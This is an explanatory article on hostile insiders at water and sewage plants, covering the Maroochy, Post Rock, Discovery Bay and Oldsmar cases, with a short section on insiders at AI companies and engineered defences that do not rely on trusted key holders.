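# Hostile insiders in industrial control and AI systems: why trust in key holders fails and what can replace it

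## Insiders, keys and control loops: the background

An insider is someone with legitimate access to an organisation, or inside knowledge of it, such as an employee, a contractor, a visiting repair technician or a person who left last month. Most everyday security, from door badges to passwords, works by recognising the people who belong, so it does little to stop one of them from doing damage. In an office the damage is mostly stolen or deleted files. At a waterworks, a factory or a power station, where computers run physical machinery, it can be a sewage spill or a wrecked turbine. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have a related problem, because a few of their staff can alter or copy systems that many people use.

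Hany Abdel-Khalik, a nuclear engineer at Purdue University, described the problem in October 2021 in the university's *Purdue researchers create ‘self-aware’ algorithm to ward off hacking attempts*. You can develop a security product and trust it, he said, but "you still have to give somebody the keys", and if that person turns on you, "all bets are off". A key here is anything that makes a system accept a person or a message as legitimate, such as a password, an access card, a cryptographic code, a special radio or a secret signal. Abdel-Khalik was describing key-based trust, in which a system accepts any action from whoever presents the right key.

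### Identity, permission and intent

A computer system usually makes two checks before it carries out a person's command. The first, authentication, establishes who the person is. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US government's standards institute, NIST, sorts evidence of identity into something you know, such as a password; something you have, such as a smart card; and something you are, such as a fingerprint. Operational technology means computers that sense or move physical things. The second check, authorisation, determines what the person may do. A shift operator at a pumping station might have permission to start and stop the pumps but not to rewrite the software that runs them.

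Neither check tests intent. Under NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), authentication is meant to establish that a claimant is a subscriber whom the system has authenticated before. A password or fingerprint can't show whether that person has since lost a promotion, taken a bribe or decided to cause damage.

Stronger authentication does little to stop a hostile insider. NIST notes that when a physical token is used alone, "physically holding the token means access is granted", so a stranger who finds a lost card can get in. Adding a PIN stops the stranger, but a saboteur who is the card's rightful owner also has the PIN and the right fingerprint, so each extra factor only confirms the saboteur's identity more firmly.

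That proof has some value afterwards, when investigators want to know who acted. Industrial sites may lack even that, because some control equipment allows only one group password for each level of access, and NIST notes that shared passwords make it hard to identify who took an action. Some of the laxity is reasonable, since an operator who has to type credentials in an emergency loses time, and a password on a critical console can be a hazard if it locks the operator out.

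Authorisation does more to limit a hostile insider, because an organisation can give each role only the permissions that the job requires, a practice known as least privilege. But some jobs require dangerous permissions. NIST's list of possible accidents at a plant includes an operator who types 100 instead of 10 as the target value for a process. The login is genuine and the operator is authorised to enter a value. A saboteur who typed 100 on purpose would pass the same checks and leave the same record.

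### Kerckhoffs's principle

In the nineteenth century the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out the principle that a cipher should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". Designs are hard to keep secret because opponents capture machines, manuals leak and former staff talk. An organisation can replace a leaked key quickly and cheaply, but if it relied on a secret design that leaked, it would have to build a new one.

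Kerckhoffs's principle protects against an enemy who knows everything about a system except the key. It does not protect against a trusted employee who has the key and turns hostile, because if secrecy depends entirely on the key, anyone who has it faces no barrier.

Industrial plants also fit the principle badly because part of their protection is that few outsiders know which valve matters or what the screens look like on a normal day. An insider learns these things by doing the job, and the operator can't change a plant's pipework as easily as a password.

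### Access, equipment and knowledge

An insider can hold access, equipment and knowledge, and the difference between them shows on the day the person leaves.

Access means accounts, permissions and physical entry. The organisation can withdraw it, but someone has to remember to do so. US federal security controls include a standard procedure for departures, which Open Security Architecture's *PS-04 Personnel Termination* reproduces. The organisation disables the person's system access within a time limit it chooses, revokes their credentials, holds an exit interview and collects its property. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *PS-4 Personnel Termination* sets the limit at 72 hours from the last day, unless a supervisor or the personnel office directs otherwise. Three days is a long time for someone who has just lost a job to keep a working login. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure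 Security Agency (CISA) added advice on involuntary departures when it revised its insider threat guide in September 2026. According to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026), the agency recommends that managers coordinate with computer and security staff, remove physical and remote access according to the risk, recover equipment and allow no unescorted visits afterwards.

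Equipment covers laptops, access tokens, door keys, building passes and technical manuals. An organisation can recover these if someone kept a list. But returning a laptop does less to end a leaver's access to files and systems than it used to. Security Magazine points out that former staff may still have files synchronised to their own devices, passwords saved in a browser, or accounts on applications that the organisation never managed.

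People who leave an organisation keep what they know, and the federal procedure offers little to address this beyond an exit interview. The organisation can make a remembered password useless by changing it, and NIST suggests procedures for doing so when someone with access leaves. But the organisation cannot do the same with a leaver's understanding of how the plant behaves.

### Who counts as an insider

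CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* describes an insider as any person who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. The glossary in NIST's guide defines an insider more narrowly, as someone inside the security perimeter who is authorised to use a system and uses it in a way that those who gave the authorisation did not approve. Read strictly, this excludes former contractors. The broader definition fits the history better, since a former contractor carried out one of the best-known insider attacks, by radio, on the sewage system of Maroochy, Australia, in 2000.

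Current staff can do the most harm because they have access, equipment and knowledge, though their colleagues may notice. Former staff keep their knowledge and sometimes, if their departure was handled carelessly, a login or a device. Contractors and vendors have access without belonging to the organisation, and CISA classes the danger from them as third-party threats. They are easy to lose track of because the personnel office that starts the leaving procedure for employees may never hear that a vendor's technician has changed jobs.

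Outsiders can also recruit an insider. CISA calls these collusive threats and says that they frequently involve cybercriminals who want help with fraud, theft of designs or espionage. A recruit needs no grudge, so managers cannot rely on spotting an embittered colleague. The outsider also does not need to know how to break in.

CISA distinguishes deliberate acts by insiders from carelessness and honest error, which also do harm. It finds that many insiders who act on purpose want revenge for something ordinary, such as a missed promotion or bonus, or a dismissal. Malice is harder to design against than error. A machine that rejects absurd values will catch many typing mistakes, but a saboteur who knows the limits can stay within them.

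### A tank, a sensor and a pump

Insiders at industrial sites do their damage through control loops. In a village water system, for example, a sensor measures the water level in a tank. A controller, a small industrial computer, compares the measurement with a target called the set point, say three metres. It starts a pump when the level drops to 2.6 metres and stops it when the level is back at three metres. This cycle repeats every few milliseconds in some plants and every few minutes in others. The pump is the actuator, the part that acts on the physical world; in other loops it might be a valve, a circuit breaker or a motor. Operators follow the process on a screen, where they can also change the set point.

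This loop can cause a flood even when every part works. If someone sets the target above the rim, the pump will fill the tank until it overflows. A full tank will also overflow if someone replaces the true reading with a false 2.6 metres, and the operator's screen will show a tank that needs water. Engineers call the second method false data injection. Abdel-Khalik observes that whoever makes the decision will base it on fake data, which applies to human operators as well as controllers. Purdue University gives the Stuxnet virus, which damaged nuclear centrifuges in Iran in 2010, as a real-life example.

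Slow containment makes this worse. Research that CISA cites put the average time to contain an insider incident at 81 days, Security Today reports. The figure covers all kinds of insider incidents, many of them outside industrial plants, but a plant cannot count on finding the culprit before the water moves. An overflow pipe would limit the harm in both versions of the story, and no password opens or closes it. NIST advises plants to consider such simple devices when they plan for risk, and gives pressure relief valves and manual valves as examples.

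A real town has many tanks and pumps, often miles apart. SCADA, short for supervisory control and data acquisition, connects them to central computers. A small controller at each site runs the local loop and reports to a central server by radio, telephone line, cable or satellite. An operator at the central server can watch the whole network and send commands in near real time. Water and sewage utilities use SCADA, as do pipelines, electricity grids and railways. Field sites often have remote access too, so that engineers can diagnose faults without driving out. A person with the right login or device therefore does not need to be at the plant. SCADA systems usually have many spare parts and backup servers, but NIST cautions that this redundancy may not be enough against a malicious attack. Backup servers protect against breakdowns, and a harmful command from an authorised account will work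 on them as well as on the main server.

Many plants also run a digital twin, a computer model that runs alongside the real equipment and predicts what its sensors should read. For the tank, the twin would predict the level from the pump's output and the village's usual consumption. If it predicts three metres and the sensor reads 2.6, there may be a leak, a broken sensor or a forged reading. Operators use twins mainly to detect real faults. The same comparison can expose false data, unless the attacker also has a twin and can work out which false readings will look right. According to Purdue University, the simulators used to control reactors and other critical plants are easy to acquire, and an insider may have access to the plant's own.

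### What an AI company has to guard

Much of the vocabulary of industrial control also applies to AI companies, although they protect code and files rather than pumps. Training a model is a loop. A program feeds the model examples, measures how far its output is from the desired output, slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, or parameters, and repeats this a vast number of times. Like the person at the tank's controls, staff who can edit the training code or data can change the target or corrupt the measurement, and the system will keep running without a fault. According to Security Today, CISA's 2026 revision includes the danger that insiders with privileged access could poison training data or alter a model's parameters. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's cyber-intelligence agency, also treats maliciously modified data as a risk at several stages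 of an AI system's life, and covers the training process and the computers on which a model runs.

Training produces the model weights, the final values of those internal numbers. The weights are stored in one or more files, and anyone who copies them has the model. They don't fit neatly into the division between access, equipment and knowledge. An employee reaches the weights through access, which the company can withdraw. But withdrawing access doesn't remove a private copy the employee has already made, and the company may not know there is a copy to recover.

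A model in public use also runs under standing instructions, a text that the company places before each conversation to govern the model's behavior. This text works much like a set point, since one edit can change every user's answers without retraining. An employee with a legitimate reason to edit it can also misuse that access.

### Where the keys end up

Abdel-Khalik had been making his argument for some years before the remark about keys. In Purdue Research Foundation's *Covert defenses* (2018), he said that digital defences are mostly walls or fences against unauthorised outsiders. According to the same release, most experts would agree that nearly all industrial systems become vulnerable once an insider helps the attackers. *Covert Cognizance*, the project's page at Purdue's security research centre, CERIAS, adds that such adversaries can also get past passwords, biometrics and defences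 that rely on a digital twin, and concludes that plants need a "human-free" last line of defence. Abdel-Khalik has an interest in that conclusion, because he and a student have a startup to commercialise their own candidate, covert cognizance, which draws signals from the plant's own noise and hides them in its data.

"All bets are off" holds for key-based trust but is too strong as a general rule. An overflow pipe works no matter who has the password, and an operator who needs a colleague's consent for a dangerous step cannot take it alone. But many remedies just give the key to someone else. A stricter login depends on the administrator who issues logins, and an alarm depends on the engineer who has the authority to switch it off. We should therefore ask whether a defence against insiders depends on something that one person knows or holds.

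## A former contractor's attack on the Maroochy sewage system, 2000

Maroochy Shire was a rural district of about 120,000 people, some 100 kilometres north of Brisbane in Queensland, Australia. In early 2000 Vitek Boden, who had supervised the installation of its new sewage control system, used a radio and a laptop to interfere with the pumps, and about 800,000 litres of raw sewage ran into a residential area. A criminal trial followed, so the attack has a fuller public record than most sabotage. In their 2008 paper *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, Marshall Abrams of MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, and Joe Weiss, a control systems consultant, used the court's account to examine which standard controls could have prevented it. They call Boden the "ultimate insider", although he never worked for the council.

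### The system and its site supervisor

The shire's sewers ran for 880 kilometres and carried about 35 million litres a day, with 142 pumping stations. At each station a small controller started and stopped the pumps, sent alarms and took instructions from a control centre, where staff watched the network on two monitoring computers. The stations and the centre communicated over a private two-way radio network, and each controller identified itself by a station number. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), a reconstruction from public sources for the US Department of Energy, notes that staff can usually control such a system from the control room or from an access point at any one station. This saves engineers from driving between stations, but it may also let a device posing as one station affect the others.

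The contractor Hunter Watertech installed the equipment, and Boden was its site supervisor for about two years. He resigned on 3 December 1999 after a disagreement with the company. At about the same time he asked the council for a job, and it told him to ask again later. When he did, in January 2000, the council turned him down. Abrams and Weiss say that he then decided to get even with the company and the council.

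Boden was no longer authorized to use the system, but no part of it checked authorization. The radio network accepted any message that was in the right format and carried a station's number. Boden had the same model of controller as the stations, the same type of radio as the council, and a laptop with the program Hunter Watertech had written to configure the controllers. He could make his controller identify itself as any station.

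The former contractor had lost his authorised access, but the equipment and knowledge he kept still let him into the network. To shut him out, the council would have had to change how the network recognised its own stations.

### Faults that looked like installation errors

Pumps ran continually or stopped without warning. Alarms failed to reach the central computer, stations locked up, and the control centre lost contact with some of them. A faulty new system might behave the same way. Robert Stringfellow, the civil engineer in charge of the shire's water and sewage at the time, later said that it was easier at first to blame installation errors. According to *Utility hack led to security overhaul* (Crawford, 2006), Mark Tripcony, the utility's operations coordinator, told a conference that staff had suspected poorly implemented software or interference from a neighbouring control system.

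To test these explanations, Hunter Watertech came back, reinstalled the software and checked the whole system, while operators inspected pipes and valves. They found nothing wrong, but the faults continued. The system recorded almost none of its traffic beyond simple messages such as "pump running" or "tank full", so nobody could see which commands had reached a station or where they came from. Idaho National Laboratory also reports that the system normally had up to three or four faults a day before late January, so the first hostile commands were mixed in with genuine breakdowns.

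Reinstalling the software did help rule out innocent explanations. Stringfellow observed that the stations' settings kept changing afterwards in ways the system could not have produced automatically. Tripcony described a night when a systems engineer was changing settings at about 11 pm and saw that someone was changing them back. This went on for half an hour, and the staff realised they had an intruder.

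Accounts differ on when the attack began. Idaho National Laboratory puts the first intrusions in late January, and Crawford also gives January. The criminal case dated the offences from 9 February, and MITRE's *Maroochy Water Breach* (2023), an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, says February. Abrams and Weiss count at least 46 occasions between 28 February and 23 April on which Boden drove around the area sending commands. The dates differ partly because investigators could see that something had been wrong before 28 February but had much less evidence connecting it to Boden. Someone reloaded most of the software on his laptop that day, and the counts on which the jury convicted him concern intrusions from about that date.

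### The log and the renumbered station

Hunter Watertech assigned the problem to an employee named Yager, who began recording all signals and messages on the radio network. Idaho National Laboratory dates the start of the recording to early February.

At one point the messages corrupting the system appeared from the log to come from pumping station 14. Yager went to the station and found it working properly, with no sign of tampering. He concluded that another controller somewhere was using its number, so he changed the real station's number from 14 to 3, which meant that any later message from "station 14" had to be false.

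Renumbering the station required no new equipment or cryptography. Boden could forge a station's messages because he knew how the network was set up, and Yager changed one detail without telling him. Boden's forgeries still imitated station 14 accurately, but no station used that number any more.

On 16 March, when the system malfunctioned again, Yager communicated over the network with the false station and altered his program to exclude its messages. This worked only briefly, as the intruder shut Yager's computer out of the network for a short time and came back as station 1. Renumbering had exposed the false messages but could not keep the intruder out, because the network would accept the next number he chose.

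Boden could drop a station number once it stopped working, but the log was harder to get around because someone else had started it after he left and he had no control over it. Even his detailed knowledge of the sewage system did not help, since he had to transmit to stop a pump by radio, and the log captured the transmission whichever station's number it carried. The system's alarms gave no such protection because he could control them. On 23 April he disabled them at four stations, and Tripcony said that at one stage he had turned off every alarm in the system.

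Stringfellow concluded that SCADA systems must record every command and every access to a device, especially from remote sites. At Maroochy, recording began only after the first faults appeared, so the earliest intrusions left little trace. Idaho National Laboratory says engineers did not confirm that a person was causing the faults until 16 March, about five weeks after they installed the log. Abrams and Weiss think regular monitoring of the same kind might have revealed the attack sooner.

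### The spill, the arrest and the bill

The attack continued after the engineers confirmed that they were dealing with an intruder. The central computer could no longer control the stations reliably, so the council sent workers out to operate pumps by hand. On 26 March, ten days after the confirmation, the pumping station at Boomba Street in the suburb of Pacific Paradise failed. Sewage polluted more than 500 metres of open drain and flowed into a tidal canal. It also reached parks, rivers and the grounds of a Hyatt Regency hotel. *Hacker jailed for revenge sewage attacks* (Smith, 2001) quotes an environmental official, Janelle Bryant, as saying that marine life died, the creek turned black and residents could not bear the stench.

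Press reports probably overstated the size of the spill. Smith reported millions of litres and Crawford millions of gallons. Abrams and Weiss, Idaho National Laboratory and MITRE all give 800,000 litres or the equivalent, a little over 2 per cent of the sewers' daily flow.

In the last intrusion, on the evening of 23 April, someone posing as pumping station 4 disabled the alarms at four stations between about 7:30 and 9 pm. At around 10 pm police stopped Boden's car and found the controller, the laptop, the two-way radio and the leads to connect them.

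The accounts of Boden's arrest conflict. Abrams and Weiss say in their overview that a policeman happened to stop him for a traffic offence, but in their longer account, which follows the court case, he was already under suspicion and surveillance. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the council had told police that he was near its radio repeater stations. In Tripcony's version, given in Crawford's report, private investigators watched the bridges and overpasses between the Sunshine Coast and Brisbane, Boden fled, and police ran him off the road after an intrusion at about 6:30 in the morning. An evening arrest has better support, because a police computer expert testified that the configuration program on the laptop was last used at 9:31 pm that day.

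The council spent A$176,000 on repairs, monitoring, clean-up and extra security, and Hunter Watertech spent more than A$500,000. The intrusions ended with Boden's arrest, but Idaho National Laboratory reports that the number of faults did not return to normal until October because the problems he caused had compounded. Staff therefore had about five more months of repairs.

The council also faced legal trouble because the environmental regulator was trying to prosecute the utility over the pollution. Crawford writes that staff had to "let it slip" that they believed someone had hacked them. An organisation that cannot tell sabotage from bad maintenance may be held responsible for the damage.

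### What the log proved in court

Boden told police that everything in the car was his and that he used the computer for study, personal letters and his family's business. He later wrote to ask for his property back.

No one had seen Boden send a command, so the prosecution relied on a match between two records that different people had made on different machines. The laptop's startup and shutdown times were consistent with the attacks in Yager's log. Tripcony said that the last event and messages on the laptop exactly matched the utility's own radio monitoring. Separately, the records would have shown only that somebody was sending false messages and that Boden had some unusual software.

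The equipment also implicated Boden. His controller was set to identify itself as station 4, the number the intruder had used earlier that evening. The program on the laptop had no practical use except to access the council's sewage system, and the police expert found that someone had run it at least 31 times between 7 and 19 April. Serial numbers linked the radio and the controller to Hunter Watertech. Yager and others testified that the intruder knew the system in detail, probably better than the council's own technical staff did. Boden's expertise had helped him disguise the attack, but very few other people knew enough to have carried it out.

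He argued in his defence that some of the messages could have come from a malfunction or from mistakes by council employees. He pointed to three sets of identical messages, sent on the same day under the numbers 000, 099 and 004. The prosecution attributed only the 004 set to him. He argued that if the other two sets had innocent causes, the third might too.

This was a good argument, and the log alone was not enough to refute it. Lewer, an engineer who had worked on the installation, said the same configuration program had produced all three. He thought people trying to repair the damage had sent the messages from 000 and 099. Yager agreed that those two came from maintenance staff and said a different person had definitely sent the 004 messages. Repairers and a saboteur had sent identical commands, so the court needed engineers who understood the system to tell them apart.

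In October 2001 a jury convicted Boden on 30 counts. Queensland Judgments (2002), a record of the state's court decisions, lists 27 counts of computer offences, one of causing serious environmental harm and two of stealing. The judge sentenced him to two years in prison, and according to Abrams and Weiss he also had to reimburse the council for the clean-up.

Abrams and Weiss write that an appeal court rejected Boden's appeal on 21 March 2002. According to the court record, however, the Queensland Court of Appeal set aside six of his 30 convictions on 10 May 2002 and left the two-year sentence as it was. Boden had argued that the evidence did not allow the jury to reach its verdicts, so the ruling suggests that the evidence was weaker for some intrusions than for others. On 25 June 2003 the High Court of Australia refused to hear a further appeal.

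### Which controls would have stopped him

Abrams and Weiss compared the case with NIST's catalogue of security controls for US federal systems, which is also the source of the leaving procedure described in the previous section. They used the December 2007 edition, so they were judging the case in hindsight. They found no written computer security policy at either the council or the contractor, no staff training in recognising an attack, no emergency plan, and too few system records to support an investigation. They also found no sign that the contract between the two covered the contractor's personnel security.

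They write that the catalogue has controls for everything Boden did, but conclude that "a determined, knowledgeable adversary such as Vitek Boden" could potentially defeat them. Both statements are reasonable, and how far each holds depends mainly on whether the insider has already left.

Several ordinary measures would have made Boden's attack harder after he left Hunter Watertech. The simplest was for the company to check its equipment when he resigned. Nearly seven weeks passed between his resignation and the first faults, and Idaho National Laboratory considers the missing radio and controller among the easier warning signs to notice. The software would have been harder to recover, because copying a program leaves the original in place. Abrams and Weiss similarly think that encrypting portable computers would have had little or no effect, because Boden had reloaded the software himself.

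The council's leaving procedure would not have covered the attacker, because he was never its employee. Hunter Watertech knew he had left on bad terms, and the council had refused him a job. Neither fact was alarming on its own, but a contract requiring the company to report departures and account for the leaver's equipment might have helped the council connect them.

Device authentication would have been the strongest barrier. If each controller had needed a cryptographic code to join the network, and the council had cancelled the codes of missing devices, Boden's messages would have failed. But the NIST control that Abrams and Weiss quote allows a system to identify a device either through a proper authentication service or through "shared known information", such as a network address. Maroochy's station numbers were already information of that kind, so an organisation could have satisfied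 the weaker version of the control and still accepted every message Boden sent.

Crawford reports that after the attack the utility spent more than A$75,000 changing every physical lock at its pumping stations, and introduced strict controls on keys and more auditing. New locks make sense when a former supervisor may have copied the old keys, but they would not have stopped commands sent by radio from a car.

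If Boden had still been the site supervisor, he would have had the radio, controller and program for his job, and device authentication would have confirmed that his equipment was genuine. His commands would have resembled the maintenance traffic he pointed to at his trial, and he could have explained them as repairs. Background checks would probably not have helped either, because his known grievances arose at the end of his two years on the project.

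A log could still have provided evidence against Boden, but only if somebody else had kept it. Yager's log was independent of Boden because Boden had left Hunter Watertech, but it was not independent of the company, which employed Yager and had built the system. If the saboteur had still been an engineer there, the company might have asked him to investigate the faults. The council could have reduced this risk by keeping its own copy of the radio traffic, out of the contractor's reach.

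Even an independent log mostly helps after the event, and it did not prevent the spill in March. To stop a serving supervisor before he did damage, the council would have needed to require a second person's approval for changes to a station's settings, or to install equipment that limited the damage whatever the command. For example, a float switch could be wired to start a pump whenever the sewage rose too high, with no way to override it by radio. A supervisor with the right keys could still disconnect the switch, but only in person at each station.

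## A former worker's login to a Kansas water plant, 2019

In 2019, Wyatt Travnichek shut down a drinking-water plant in Kansas with a mobile phone and a pass code that his former employer had not changed. Nineteen years earlier, Boden had needed a radio, a controller and a car to reach the pumps at Maroochy.

The plant belonged to Ellsworth County Rural Water District No. 1, known as Post Rock. According to the *Indictment* (2021) in the U.S. District Court, District of Kansas, it served more than 1,500 retail customers and 10 wholesale customers across eight counties. Travnichek worked there from January 2018 until he resigned in January 2019. His duties included logging in remotely after hours to check on the plant.

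### The shutdown and the court case

Post Rock's staff logged in through GoToMyPC, a commercial program for operating a computer remotely. They shared one account, and a shared pass code opened the plant's control software. Idaho National Laboratory, which reconstructed the case from public sources, reports that the utility did not change the shared credentials after Travnichek left. On the evening of 27 March 2019 he used them to shut down the plant and turn off one of its filters.

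An operator monitoring the plant remotely saw it go down and lost remote access, according to Newser's *Former Worker Admits Taking Rural Water System Down*, which summarises a local newspaper's courtroom report. The operator drove to the plant and found the filter off and other controls changed.

The effect on the water is poorly documented. A customer service specialist at the utility said the water was not affected. *Kansas Man Pleads Guilty to Water Facility Tampering* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Kansas, 2021) quotes an FBI official who said Travnichek had "directly placed the public in harm's way". Neither gave measurements. The danger would have depended on whether water kept flowing to customers while treatment was off, and on how much treated water the district had in storage. Idaho National Laboratory could not establish how long the plant was down.

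Investigators used an internet address to trace the intrusion to Travnichek's phone and established that he had it with him at the time. He told them he had been too drunk to remember the night, and he would not say why he had done it. In October 2021 he pleaded guilty to tampering with a public water system and to recklessly damaging a protected computer, which carry maximum sentences of 20 years and five years. Both sides recommended 12 months and one day in prison and left the decision to the judge.

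His plea does not establish that he meant to make anyone ill. The indictment defines tampering as requiring an intention to harm "persons", but the law counts companies and public bodies as persons, and the grand jury charged him with intending to harm the water district itself.

### Personal and shared accounts

If Travnichek had had his own account, an administrator could have disabled it on his last day without affecting anyone else. To shut him out of a shared account, the district had to choose a new pass code and give it to every remaining user, including whoever was on call that night. This takes little time but is easy to put off, and the district has to repeat it whenever somebody leaves.

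The shared account also helped hide Travnichek. Idaho National Laboratory thinks his login would probably not have looked suspicious in the records. He was identified through his phone.

Small utilities have few people to manage computer access. Elmer Ronnenbaum of the Kansas Rural Water Association said that many communities have to go 80 to 100 miles to find someone who understands computer systems. That may explain why a rural plant relies on a single shared login. But a plant doesn't need a specialist to change a pass code, as long as remembering to do it is part of someone's job.

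### Access that the employer may not know about

Rambler Gallo's access would have been harder to withdraw because he had set up part of it himself. He was the instrumentation and control technician for a private company that ran the water treatment plant at Discovery Bay, a California town of about 15,000 people. The company kept its control network off the internet, and staff reached it from a laptop at the site. According to the *Indictment* (2023) in the U.S. District Court, Northern District of California, Gallo installed TeamViewer, a remote-control program, on that laptop and on his own computer. He resigned on 9 December 2020. On 15 January 2021 he began using this link to reach the control system and uninstalled the software that monitored water pressure, filtration and chemical levels. He then turned off the servers, according to *Tracy Resident Charged With Computer Attack On Discovery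 Bay Water Treatment Facility* (2023), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California.

An administrator could have cancelled every login the company had issued to Gallo and still missed the program on the laptop. To find it, someone would have needed to compare the software on the machine with a list of what belonged there. Gallo was the technician who looked after the machine at Discovery Bay, and at a small site that technician is the natural person to ask.

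He pleaded guilty, and the court sentenced him on 8 May 2024 (Water Education Foundation, *Man gets home confinement for cyber attack*). He received six months of home confinement and 36 months of probation, and had to forfeit his computer and pay $44,250 in restitution (St. Clair, 2024, *Technician whose actions threatened safety of Discovery Bay's water supply sentenced*). He had faced up to ten years in prison.

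Gallo's link still worked 37 days after he resigned, and Travnichek's pass code still worked about two months after he left. Some employers take longer to revoke access. Ezekiel Potter, a computer support specialist, left an Iowa school district in April 2023 and kept his credentials. ThaiCERT's *Former U.S. School District IT Employee Sentenced to Prison for 21-Month Cyberattack* (2026) describes attacks that lasted more than 21 months.

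Closing every access route on each man's last day of work would probably have stopped all three. It would not have stopped an attack a month earlier, when each still needed the access for his job. Travnichek could have shut down the plant on any evening in 2018 when it was his job to monitor it, and a worker who plans sabotage can do it before resigning.

### What a pump can't do

The size of a pump, like an overflow pipe, sets a limit that no password can change. Take a pump that adds a treatment chemical to drinking water. The dose in the water is the amount of chemical fed in per hour divided by the amount of water flowing past per hour. Suppose the pump can deliver at most 1 litre an hour of a solution that contains 500 grams per litre, and 100 cubic metres of water pass in that hour:

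- chemical fed in: 1 litre/hour × 500 g/litre = 500 g/hour
- highest dose: 500 g/hour ÷ 100 m³/hour = 5 g/m³, which is 5 mg/litre

If an intruder or a hostile operator enters 500 mg/litre on the control screen, the water will still get only 5 mg/litre, because that is the most the pump can deliver at full speed.

The Florida Department of Environmental Protection (2024) gives water operators the same relation in American units. In either form, the dose rises as the flow falls, and at 20 cubic metres an hour the same pump can reach 25 mg/litre. The designer therefore has to calculate with the lowest flow at which the pump can run, or wire the pump to lose power when the flow drops. The calculation also assumes one pump and one strength of solution. If a standby pump can run at the same time, the maximum dose doubles.

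Staff can manually lower the maximum dose that some pumps deliver. H2M's *Sodium Hydroxide Treatment System* (2023), an engineering specification for pumps that dose caustic soda, calls for a maximum speed and a separate manual control for the length of each stroke. With a short stroke, the pump delivers a modest dose even at full speed, and someone has to go to the pump to lengthen the stroke.

A mechanical relief valve protects against pressure in a similar way. A spring holds it shut until the water pushes harder than the spring, with no computer involved. A hard-wired cut-out is a switch that stops a machine through its own wiring. Slides from the American Public Works Association (APWA) suggest protecting water mains from too much pressure with a pressure switch after each pump, wired to the pump's controller. If the controller is programmable, a technician in Gallo's position might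 change how it responds to the switch, whereas a switch that cuts power to the motor directly has no program to change.

Most of these devices prevent too much of something. Travnichek and Gallo instead stopped treatment or the monitoring of it, and a small pump doesn't protect against someone who turns it off. A plant can guard against this by fitting an outlet valve that stays open only while the disinfectant pump is running. A saboteur could then interrupt the supply but would find it much harder to send out untreated water. The town would use its stored water until somebody restarted the plant.

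### Storage time, and what happened at Oldsmar

Storage time is the volume of stored water divided by the rate at which customers use it. A tank of 3,000 cubic metres that supplies 100 cubic metres an hour lasts 30 hours. The tank also delays bad water on its way to the taps, but less reliably, because water mixes in the tank and some of the new water leaves early in diluted form.

The treatment plant at Oldsmar, Florida, which serves 15,000 customers, had a similar delay. On 5 February 2021 an operator saw the setting for sodium hydroxide, or lye, go from 100 to 11,100 parts per million, and put it back at once. Lye controls acidity and is dangerous at high concentrations. Idaho National Laboratory reports that, according to city officials, the change would have taken 24 to 36 hours to affect the drinking water. The officials also said that alarms throughout the system would have detected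 the change in acidity (Connecticut Public, 2021).

The county sheriff announced that somebody had broken into the plant's computers, and Idaho National Laboratory's December 2022 account treats the event as an attack. The evidence for that now looks thin. In 2023 the FBI said it had been unable to confirm that a targeted intrusion caused the incident, according to CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?*. Al Braithwaite, then the city manager, went further, saying the FBI had concluded that there was no sign of outside access and that the likely cause was the same employee who had been praised for catching the change. The water industry's information-sharing centre had earlier suggested a typing error. An operator who meant to change 100 to 111 but didn't delete the last two zeros would have entered 11,100. The sheriff's office still had the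 case open in 2023.

The delay would have helped the operators no matter who changed the setting or why, since it depends on the amount of water in the system. But somebody still has to notice the problem before the tank empties, and a saboteur on the night shift may be the only person watching.

Oldsmar also shows why plants don't always install the smallest possible pump. Its groundwater is brackish and needs different amounts of lye at different times, so the control system accepted a wide range of settings. A tight limit on the pump might have kept the operators from adding enough lye when the water needed more.

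### Cyber-informed engineering

Idaho National Laboratory has developed this way of thinking into a general method called cyber-informed engineering. Wright and Sachs (2023), in *Engineering-In Cybersecurity*, explain that engineers begin with the worst things a system could do, such as sending out undisinfected water, and look for the digital actions that could cause them. They then change the design so that those actions are impossible or do less damage, preferably before anyone buys the equipment.

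Wright and Sachs rank the remedies in an order borrowed from workplace safety. The best is to make the harmful event impossible, though they concede that this can rarely be done. Next comes replacing the dangerous function with a safer one, and then adding an engineered control, such as a manual override, which they warn must not depend on a digital mechanism. Policies and procedures are cheap but rank lower because they are less effective. Withdrawing a departing worker's access falls into this last group.

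Post Rock might have been able to eliminate remote control of the plant. Travnichek's after-hours task was to monitor the plant, which required seeing the screen but not operating the controls. A link that only displayed readings would have let staff do this without allowing a former employee, or a current one at home, to switch anything off. The disadvantage is that staff could no longer have fixed small faults remotely at night and would have had to drive in, as the operator did on 27 March.

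*CIE Analysis Process for Engineered Systems* (Lampe, Ohrt and Smith, 2025) sets out a four-step version of the method for existing plants. The team defines what the system is for, then lists its data and the sequence in which its equipment acts. It then works through that sequence, asking what would happen if a hostile person blocked or falsified a signal or altered a command. Finally, it chooses remedies. The team needs good records, including a list of every component that could connect to a network, even if the connection is disabled. Many small utilities would have to make this list first.

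The method was not designed specifically for insiders, and some of its remedies work poorly against them. Idaho National Laboratory's 2025 report *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE)* describes engineered controls as acting at both the physical and the algorithmic level. An algorithmic control might be a line in a controller's program that rejects any dose above 5 mg/litre. That would stop a typing error, or an intruder who had only an operator's login. But Gallo's job included maintaining and improving the controllers, so a saboteur in that job could rewrite the line. A pump too small to deliver an overdose is a better defence against such a person.

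Cost is another limit. Engineered controls add to the cost of ordinary security, since Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide* presents the method as a complement to existing standards. An old plant may need new pumps and wiring, and the engineers first have to find out what is there. According to a guest column in Water Online (2026), undocumented connections build up with each digital upgrade and become harder to identify and more expensive to correct. Still, a pressure switch is cheap compared with a monitoring programme. The same column mentions a wastewater utility that invested $13.4 million in security for its control systems, far more than a district with 1,500 retail customers could afford.

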